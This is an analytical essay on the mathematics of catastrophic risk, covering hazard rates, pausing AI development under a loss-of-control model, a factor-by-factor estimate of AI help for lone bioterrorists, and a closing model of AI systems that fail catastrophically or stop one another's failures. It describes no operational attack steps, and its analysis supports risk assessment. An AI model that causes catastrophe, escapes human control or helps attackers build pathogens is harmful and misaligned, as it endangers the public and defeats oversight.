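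Shovelain and Turchin also note that changing p by a factor of ten shifts the whole curve by only about five years (ln(10)/k, or 4.6 years). This helps because p is usually the least certain input. A thousandfold error in p, which would make a constant-hazard estimate worthless, moves the date by 14 years. But the date now depends heavily on k and on growth continuing. If the number of actors levels off at 10,000, the hazard rate levels off too, and p matters as much as it does in a constant-hazard estimate. The median wait from then on would be seven years if p is one in 100,000 per year, and about 700 years if p is one in ten million.

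The evidence for such rapid growth is thin. The draft cites the falling price of DNA sequencing and Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. It adds that, given how wealth is distributed in the United States, halving a price may triple the number of people who can pay it. But making and releasing a pathogen takes much more than being able to afford a machine. In another version of the model, each actor also becomes more dangerous, with a yearly chance that climbs from 0.02 per cent to 37 per cent in under three years. Catastrophe then becomes nearly certain within a single doubling. Shovelain and Turchin concede that this is an oversimplification, because people would hesitate to start something almost sure to kill them.

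They also suggest that a smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. They cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If the hazard rates always kept that ratio, and a smaller catastrophe always ended the danger, the larger one would come first only a quarter to a third of the time. Neither assumption is safe. They note that if access spreads very quickly, many smaller disasters could arrive together and amount to a global one.

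### Hazards that fall

A hazard that never reaches zero can still have a finite total. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year, it adds up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, over an unlimited future. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 18 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes in the first century.

A slower decline may not be enough. The second row of the table shows a hazard that also starts at 1 per cent and at first falls just as fast, but then falls only in proportion to 1/t. (The formula is 0.01/(1 + t/20), with t in years.)

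| How a hazard of 1% a year changes | Chance within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 100% |
| Falls as 1/t | 30% | 54% | 89% | 100% |
| Falls 5% a year | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In the second row, each tenfold increase in time eventually adds the same amount to H, so the total has no limit. The danger would shrink with every generation, but a catastrophe would still almost certainly happen eventually. A hazard that falls as any power of time greater than one, such as 1/t², has a finite total.

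When access spreads while defences improve, the outcome depends on which is faster. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, the number of actors grows at 10 per cent a year, and each actor's chance of success falls at 5 per cent a year as defences improve. The hazard then grows at 5 per cent a year, and the median wait for a catastrophe is 30 years. If each actor's chance of success falls at 15 per cent a year instead, the hazard shrinks at 5 per cent a year, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 18 per cent.

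Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open with a discovery and close with a protective technology, so the hazard rises and then drops. How long they stay open matters a great deal if access is spreading in the meantime. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and grows continuously at 20 per cent a year until a vaccine platform or similar defence ends it. The total chance of catastrophe is 9 per cent if the defence arrives after 15 years and 24 per cent if it arrives after 20, because the hazard is much higher in the five extra years than in the earlier ones.

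### Surviving a billion years

Over very long periods, whether the hazard stays constant or falls matters more than any other assumption. *The Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. At that constant rate, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

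The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic against Bostrom, who calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that humanity could otherwise last a billion years, or ten million centuries. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), Thorstad notes that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 1.6 in a million per century (the formula gives 1.8). Many people who make such arguments put the current risk above 10 per cent per century, more than 50,000 times higher. A cumulative reduction that sounds tiny may therefore be enormous when stated per century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) treats overlooking this as the first of three errors that inflate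 the value of reducing the risk.

A decent chance of lasting a billion years is harder still to achieve. For even odds, the risk must average about one in 14 million per century.

The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before a long safe one. Joe Benton, commenting on Thorstad's post, imagines ten centuries with a 10 per cent risk each, followed by centuries with a risk of one in a hundred million each. Humanity would then have a 32 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Another commenter, Dan Keys, gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a billion years after that. Raising the first figure from 1 to 1.01 per cent would then produce Bostrom's tiny cumulative reduction.

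The reply's arithmetic is correct, and it shows why an average rate per century can mislead when the danger comes early. But the reply still depends on later centuries being almost perfectly safe. Thorstad answers that such a large fall in the hazard needs an explanation, since technology drives the risk and is advancing quickly, and that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it.

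### State risk and step risk

How risk accumulates over time depends partly on what produces the hazard. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing state risks, which come from being in a condition, from step risks, which come from moving into a new one. Asteroids are a state risk. One is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year for it to happen. With a step risk, the total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Switching on the first superintelligent machine may be an example.

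A state risk adds to H every year, while a step risk adds to it once. The best date for a risky step therefore depends on how fast preparation makes it safer and how dangerous waiting is. Suppose that a step would carry a 10 per cent risk today, that each year of preparation removes 5 per cent of the remaining step risk, and that waiting carries a 0.1 per cent risk per year. The first year of waiting lowers the step risk by half a percentage point and adds a tenth of a point of state risk. Waiting stops reducing the total risk once the step risk is down to about 2 per cent, after a little over thirty years. The total risk is then about 5 per cent, half the risk of taking the step today.

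According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post about Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risk of remaining without advanced AI was low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

### Whether slowing down makes the world safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that slowing technology down can make a catastrophe more likely in the long run. In the paper's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level once. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all the levels. Faster progress lowers the total by reducing the time spent at each level.

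Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technological development with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year before it reaches safety. At the current pace this takes 40 years, and the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent. At twice the pace it is 18 per cent, and at half the pace 55 per cent. If progress stops partway through, the annual risk stays at 1 per cent indefinitely, and catastrophe is eventually certain. People living through an acceleration might think it was making things worse, because the dangerous years would arrive sooner.

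If advanced technology never becomes safe enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite, catastrophe is certain at the original pace, so acceleration cannot make it more likely but can make it happen sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it increases by a fixed amount each year when the economy grows at a steady rate. If that amount is 0.01 percentage points, the median survival time is 118 years, and doubling the growth rate cuts it to 83. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy in this way.

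Their result also holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. If danger grows slowly, as the square root of time, the total hazard H is 2 and civilization has a 14 per cent chance of lasting. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, H is infinite and the chance is zero. Speeding up pathogen design while vaccine research keeps to its old pace would be an example.

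Step risk weakens the argument further. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, a reader objects that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should fall close to zero, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model accounts for this by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well as its level. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard, the dangerous period is twice as risky but half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before the next, the total risk doubles. When all the risk comes from new steps, stopping altogether is safest.

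When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed is usually somewhere between the slowest and the fastest possible. Suppose that at the current pace a dangerous stretch adds 0.2 to H from state risk and 0.1 from step risk, and that doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard per unit time. The total is then lowest at about 1.4 times the current pace. If state risk instead adds 0.05 and step risk 0.25, the total at the current pace is still 0.3, but it is lowest at a little under half that pace. Someone who knows only the overall risk therefore cannot tell whether to speed up or slow down.

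In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they say that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. However, a positive rate could still be far below the present one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason for the hazard to fall, which is what Thorstad asks for. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and later falls, as pollution does when a country industrializes and then cleans up. The total hazard over time is finite only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough (in economists' terms, if relative risk aversion is greater than 1). At exactly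 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

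The illustration also assumes an ideal planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone. A commenter quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries take dangerous risks because they fear conquest or competitive disadvantage, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. The objection is strong for weapons and AI, where the danger comes largely from rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They add that their argument is not a reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

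### Pausing AI

Two papers from November 2026 apply state and step hazards to a pause in AI development. The economist Li Gan wrote both using the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control.

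In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(-S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets the speed to zero, so step hazard stops, but state hazard continues because the existing models are still running. If safety research goes on during the pause, S grows, and the hazard of every later model is lower. A pause therefore reduces the total if the knowledge it produces removes more hazard from the future than the waiting adds.

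In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If development starts with a 12-month pause, during which safety research continues at its usual level and computing power does not grow, the hazard after the pause is 0.49. The pause itself adds only 0.02, because the first models are not very dangerous. The total is 0.51, or a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

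That 40 per cent went into the model as an assumption, however, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce it.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement of the same group |
| Chance of catastrophe under a government cap on risk | 40% | Judgement of the same group, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause |
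| Share of the hazard that is state hazard | half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the hazard in the second half of the rise in capability | three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% |

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and Gan says the numbers are judgements, not estimates. Some other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, including surveys of AI researchers, cited by Gan, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that safety lessons from early models fully protect later ones.

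The model can show how the value of a pause depends on these assumptions. A pause is most valuable near the start, when waiting sacrifices little and most of the hazard is still ahead. In the main scenario, a short pause with the usual safety research is no longer worthwhile after about 16 of the 18 months, when the current AI model is already dangerous and little hazard remains to be prevented. But if half of the early knowledge fades as AI models advance, and safety research also becomes three times as productive, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to month 9.

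If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then moves faster through the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the step hazard. If it more than doubles the hazard, the faster progress after a pause could make the pause harmful.

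Gan also tests a proposal to cap the monthly hazard, with the cap set at about 4.9 per cent for the whole industry. If the hazard stayed at the cap for the 30 months of a delayed takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed with no cap. The policies he simulates are much safer because they keep the hazard well below the cap for most of the period. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk would do better to cap the cumulative hazard directly.

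The other paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), looks at a pause agreed between two rival countries, where the risk of cheating changes over time. Both sides' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs fewer than six after two years. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both durations depend on payoffs that Gan assumed for each country, but the same problem would affect any long pause that doesn't limit the growth of computing power.

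### Surgery or Russian roulette

Waiting looks much more dangerous if ordinary deaths count as part of the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. A heart patient who accepts an operation takes one large risk of death instead of a small daily risk that accumulates.

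In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, they live about 1,400 more years, the average if their death rate stayed at that of healthy 20-year-olds today. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 - 40/1400, or 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

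When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety improves moderately slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting gains little if progress is very slow. For many settings he favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

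This advice differs from a long delay mainly because it counts a different outcome as the catastrophe. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent step risk that shrinks by 5 per cent a year, waiting for thirty years minimized the chance of extinction, because the risk of extinction in the meantime was only 0.1 per cent a year. An average person with 40 years left has a yearly chance of dying of around 2.5 per cent. If the catastrophe is that person's death, the first year of waiting adds far more risk than the half a percentage point it removes, and the best course is to launch at once.

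Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to that choice in *Full speed ahead!*, noting that an immediate launch comes out best in some of Bostrom's cases even with a 95 per cent chance of doom. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks that most people are far less single-minded about their own well-being than Bostrom's calculation assumes. He also fears that policymakers will read the results as advice, despite the limits Bostrom states.

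His other complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a heart patient decides for himself, while a handful of developers would be deciding for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the step. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

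## A worked estimate: AI help for lone biological attackers

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the non-profit research organisation GovAI tries to convert the test scores into a probability of catastrophe. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, and he counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

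Righetti's main AI scenario supposes that, in a controlled trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1 to 11 per cent. It also supposes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that judges chosen by the US national security community rate "satisfactory". If both happened and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to about 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

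### The six factors

The model multiplies six factors and estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Factor | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
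| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | Expert opinion |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) | Past plots and crimes, expert opinion |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | Rates of other rare violence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same | Private conversations with experts |
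| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same | Natural epidemics |

The evidence is best for the first and last rows. For laboratory skill, Righetti found only one earlier numerical estimate, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5 per cent chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 per cent. He also used error rates from other skilled work. Surgeons make mistakes about 3 per cent of the time, and people who failed that often at each of 14 hard steps would complete the whole procedure 65 per cent of the time. He notes that this figure is probably too low, since anyone who has completed ten steps is likely to be good at the eleventh.

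Laboratory skill also depends on patience. Righetti assumes that about half of the remaining attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so only 8 per cent of those who put in a month would last a year. Without AI, most of the graduates who succeed would come from this persistent minority. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help the people who usually give up within three to six months.

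The practical obstacles include obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's comparisons range from plots against American presidents since the Second World War, in which two out of 32 injured the target, to elaborate heists, in which 18 out of 23 succeeded. His success rate for graduates is 26 per cent in his detailed tables, 33 per cent in his summary table and 50 per cent in his text. The summary table also mislabels the success rates as the share who would be caught or stopped. Using 50 per cent for everyone without a doctorate would nearly double the risk in the AI scenario, to about 2 per cent a year.

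The figures for motive have the weakest support. Righetti counts about two cases in thirty years of a science graduate who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also divides the 32 plots against presidents by 400 million person-years, which gives about 0.1 per million. Americans have lived nearly 20 billion person-years since 1945, so the rate for the whole population would be about 0.002 per million. The 400 million figure presumably covers only a group such as graduates, but assassins come from the whole population.

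### Which factor moves the result most

Multiplying the central values in the table gives about 98,000 capable people, one successful release every 130 years, and a 0.15 per cent annual chance of an epidemic. People with doctorates account for a fifth of the capable people but three quarters of the risk, because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as graduates.

In the AI scenario, he raises laboratory success to 40 per cent for people with doctorates, 11 per cent for graduates and 1 per cent for others. He also assumes that graduates and others become twice as willing to try because they know they are more likely to succeed. Changing these inputs separately shows how much each one contributes.

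| Change from the baseline | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Others' laboratory skill rises to 1% | 0.25% |
| Doctorate-holders' skill rises to 40% | 0.27% |
| Graduates' skill rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| All three groups gain skill | 0.68% |
| All three gain skill, and graduates and others become twice as willing | 1.13% |

(The last figure is slightly above Righetti's own 1.05 per cent because he ran simulations over the whole ranges instead of multiplying central values.)

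Raising graduates' laboratory skill has the largest effect of any single change. But almost half of the total increase depends on assuming that people become more willing to attack, which no laboratory trial can test. Skill and willingness multiply, so a small change in one matters more when the other is high. Righetti's own tests also show this. Annual deaths stay below 10,000 when only graduates' skill rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when only their willingness rises, to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 when both rise.

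The most important uncertainty is how willing people with doctorates are to attempt an attack. Moving this factor from the bottom to the top of its range raises the baseline from 0.05 to 1.2 per cent a year, so uncertainty about the motives of some 150,000 people matters as much as the whole effect of AI. Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, to review the model. Four of the 11 thought that technical training makes people less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought it makes them more likely to.

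If people with doctorates were only as willing as other graduates, the baseline would fall to 0.05 per cent but the AI scenario would still reach 0.9 per cent, so AI would multiply the risk by 19 instead of seven. Assuming that scientists are unusually peaceful would therefore lower the estimate of today's risk but hardly change the estimate for the AI scenario.

If unskilled people are as willing as skilled ones to attempt an attack, the baseline's motive figures imply two or three serious attempts worldwide each year, nearly all of them hopeless. Yet a database Righetti consulted lists only 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He argues that such records miss many cases, and reports that some specialists believe the true rate of attempts to use the poison ricin in the United States is more than 30 times the public count. The motive figures fit the record only if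 most attempts stay secret or unskilled people rarely try.

### Ten years of risk, and the number of deaths

Righetti's median estimates of 0.15 per cent a year without AI help and 1.0 per cent with it compound to 1.5 and 9.6 per cent over ten years. These totals treat each annual rate as known, but his 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year without AI help, and from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent with it. The medians are also lower than the means. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), averaging over the possible rates gives a ten-year risk of about 3 per cent without AI help and 17 per cent with it.

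Part of the risk depends on a single unknown fact, whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, and this matters more over longer periods. To get his 20 per cent chance that a release becomes an epidemic, Righetti multiplies a 40 per cent chance that such a design exists, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80 per cent chance that it spreads. The product is 16 per cent, which he rounds up. If no known design would work, every attacker who relies on one will fail, however many try, though new discoveries could make a working design available later. Suppose the annual risk averages 1.0 per cent across a 40 per cent chance that the danger is real and a 60 per cent chance that it is zero. The total risk over a century is then 37 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the annual risk were a constant 1.0 per cent. Over ten years the difference is small, 9.0 per cent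 compared with 9.6.

The death toll also needs correcting. Dividing the extra 12,000 deaths a year by the extra 0.85 percentage points of risk gives 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but the model's input is 2.5 million. This is probably because 2.5 million is a mean, while the headline deaths are medians of the simulated results. A lognormal distribution with the stated range of 0.1 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

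"Expected deaths" usually means the mean. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, their means are about 8,000 deaths a year at the baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario, an increase of about 50,000, which would be four times the published figure. Most of that increase comes from a small chance that both the probability and the death toll are far above their central values.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

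Righetti took some of his evidence from a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent.

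The survey's death threshold is ten times Righetti's, which should lower its probability. But its definition also covers laboratory accidents and is not limited to lone attackers, which should raise the probability. The similarity of 0.3 and 0.15 per cent therefore supports his model less than it seems to.

The experts then estimated the same risk under various assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
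|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds.

Respondents disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. Righetti reports that even the middle half of the answers on how many graduates could make a virus spans several orders of magnitude. Answers on whether a design with epidemic potential already exists formed two clusters, so the median is close to hardly anyone's view.

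One of the conditions had already been met. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, describes a follow-up test which found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

o3's passing the test does not establish that the annual risk is now 1.5 per cent, because a forecaster who imagines AI reaching that milestone in the 2030s may also be imagining better laboratory robots and cheaper equipment. When the same institute questioned a new panel after o3 had passed, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The new panel had different members, who may not have known about o3, but their answer suggests that the test is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

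### Multiplying factors or asking for the total

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a general version of Righetti's approach. It has six steps:

1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
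3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each indicator changes each factor.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, keeping their ranges.

They designed the method for several dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, but have applied it most fully to cyberattacks. They want to be able to say, for example, that a model with a certain score will probably cause more than a billion dollars of damage a year. Aviation regulators already set numerical limits, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

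Critics object that it may be more informative to show experts the AI model and ask how much damage they expect. Attacks could multiply once one kind proves profitable, and defenders would spend more as their losses grew. An expert who estimates the total can allow for these reactions, which a product of fixed factors leaves out. The critics add that if experts agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and the organisers' choice of risk model hides that disagreement.

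Supporters of the method reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts asked to estimate the total risk may each be imagining a different attack. They accept that multiplying the answers could cancel this advantage. They also accept that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, though modelling the links between them would require more guesses. Their main defence is that an estimate of the total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in choosing safeguards. They want to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the models.

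Righetti's 11 reviewers estimated each factor and then gave an overall judgement, which they could set higher or lower than the product. Their medians were 0.1 per cent a year without AI help and 0.6 per cent with it, a little below his own figures. This only mildly confirms his estimates, because the reviewers had read them in a draft. He also warned the reviewers that long chains of factors tend to give totals that are too low when people treat the stages as independent.

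The critics are right that a product of factors can omit something important. Righetti, for example, had to add by hand the reaction that doubles willingness. But asking forecasters for the total risk has not produced agreement either. In the new panel, a quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Listing the factors at least makes it possible to find out which one they disagree about.

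### What novices achieve in a laboratory

The new panel's main task was to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to use the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of the group with AI. If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages correspond to five people and four people.

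The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 per cent.

The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. A rough 95 per cent interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. A pooled analysis of the separate tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the result was also consistent with no benefit. But the trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 AI fell short of the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, on tasks easier than making a complete virus.

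AI helps novices much more on written tests. In another 2026 study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The gap between test and laboratory results suggests that lack of knowledge was not novices' main obstacle. They also need hands-on practice and enough experience to notice when the AI is wrong. In Righetti's model, a gain in test scores should therefore count as a much smaller gain in graduates' laboratory skill.

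After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. The range of answers also narrowed. But the forecasters had seen one another's predictions by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

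Parry and colleagues also asked what a more worrying trial would imply. If 25 per cent of the AI group and only 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, the median risk would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. In Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory skill of everyone without a doctorate by five, and changing nothing else, also doubles the annual risk. His sevenfold increase requires a larger gain in skill, more capable experts and greater willingness to attack.

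The forecasters expected slow progress, with 7 per cent of novices succeeding with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, while respondents to the earlier survey badly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test. The trial's models are more than a year old, so its result is an estimate for mid-2025, and current models may be able to do more.

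Experts may be gaining more. In one of Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plan was not fully workable. Producing a virus takes much more than a written plan, and no laboratory trial of AI help for experts appears to have been published. If AI doubled the share of people with doctorates who could succeed and did nothing for anyone else, the risk in Righetti's model would be 0.27 per cent a year, or 2.7 per cent over ten years.

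Other evidence concerns the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now operate specialised biological models, which makes the models more accessible to novices and lets experts test many more designs. In a second scenario, Righetti assumes that AI also helps discover new viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because he assumes the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

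## Judging whether more AI systems lower or raise the total

In Righetti's model, AI only helps attackers. The same technology could also help to stop them, and people disagree about whether the world is safer with few powerful AI systems or with many. If each system has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, every new one adds to the total risk, as another person with a doomsday button would. But unlike that person, an AI system might also notice another system's attack, block it or limit the damage, so adding a system could also reduce the risk from the others.

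Adding AI systems creates more possible sources of catastrophe, but also more systems that could prevent one. Which effect is larger depends on how often one system would stop another, and a short calculation gives the break-even point.

### Failures and defenders

Suppose that n AI systems exist, and that each has a chance p per year of going wrong in a way that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Each of the other systems independently has a chance q of stopping it. The failure gets past one defender with probability 1 - q, and past all of them with probability (1 - q)^(n-1). The expected number of unstopped failures per year is therefore

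n p (1 - q)^(n-1).

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p or q. As with np earlier, a result well below 1 is close to the chance of at least one catastrophe.

If each system has a 10% chance of stopping another's failure (q = 0.1), adding a second system nearly doubles the total risk, because it doubles the number of possible failures and the systems stop only a tenth of them. If p is the risk from a single system, the total peaks at almost 4p with nine or ten systems and falls back to p at about 35. The peak is much higher when systems are less likely to stop each other's failures. With q = 0.01, the total reaches 37p at about 100 systems and returns to p only at about 645.

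The same reasoning gives a test that does not require q to be constant. Let s be the chance that a failure escapes all the other systems. The total for n systems is n p s, compared with p for a single system, so n systems are safer than one only if s is below 1/n. Adding systems lowers the total only if s falls faster than 1/n. For two systems to be no more dangerous than one, each must stop at least half of the other's failures. With five systems, each must stop at least 33 per cent of any other system's failures, and this minimum falls to 23 per cent with ten systems and 4.5 per cent with a hundred.

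Some failures may be impossible for any other system to stop. If c is their share of all failures, the expected number of unstopped failures is

n p [c + (1 - c)(1 - q)^(n-1)].

| Number of systems (q = 0.1) | Every failure can be stopped | 5% of failures cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0p | 1.0p |
| 2 | 1.8p | 1.8p |
| 10 | 3.9p | 4.2p |
| 20 | 2.7p | 3.6p |
| 35 | 1.0p | 2.7p |
| 50 | 0.3p | 2.8p |
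| 100 | practically 0 | 5.0p |
| 200 | practically 0 | 10.0p |

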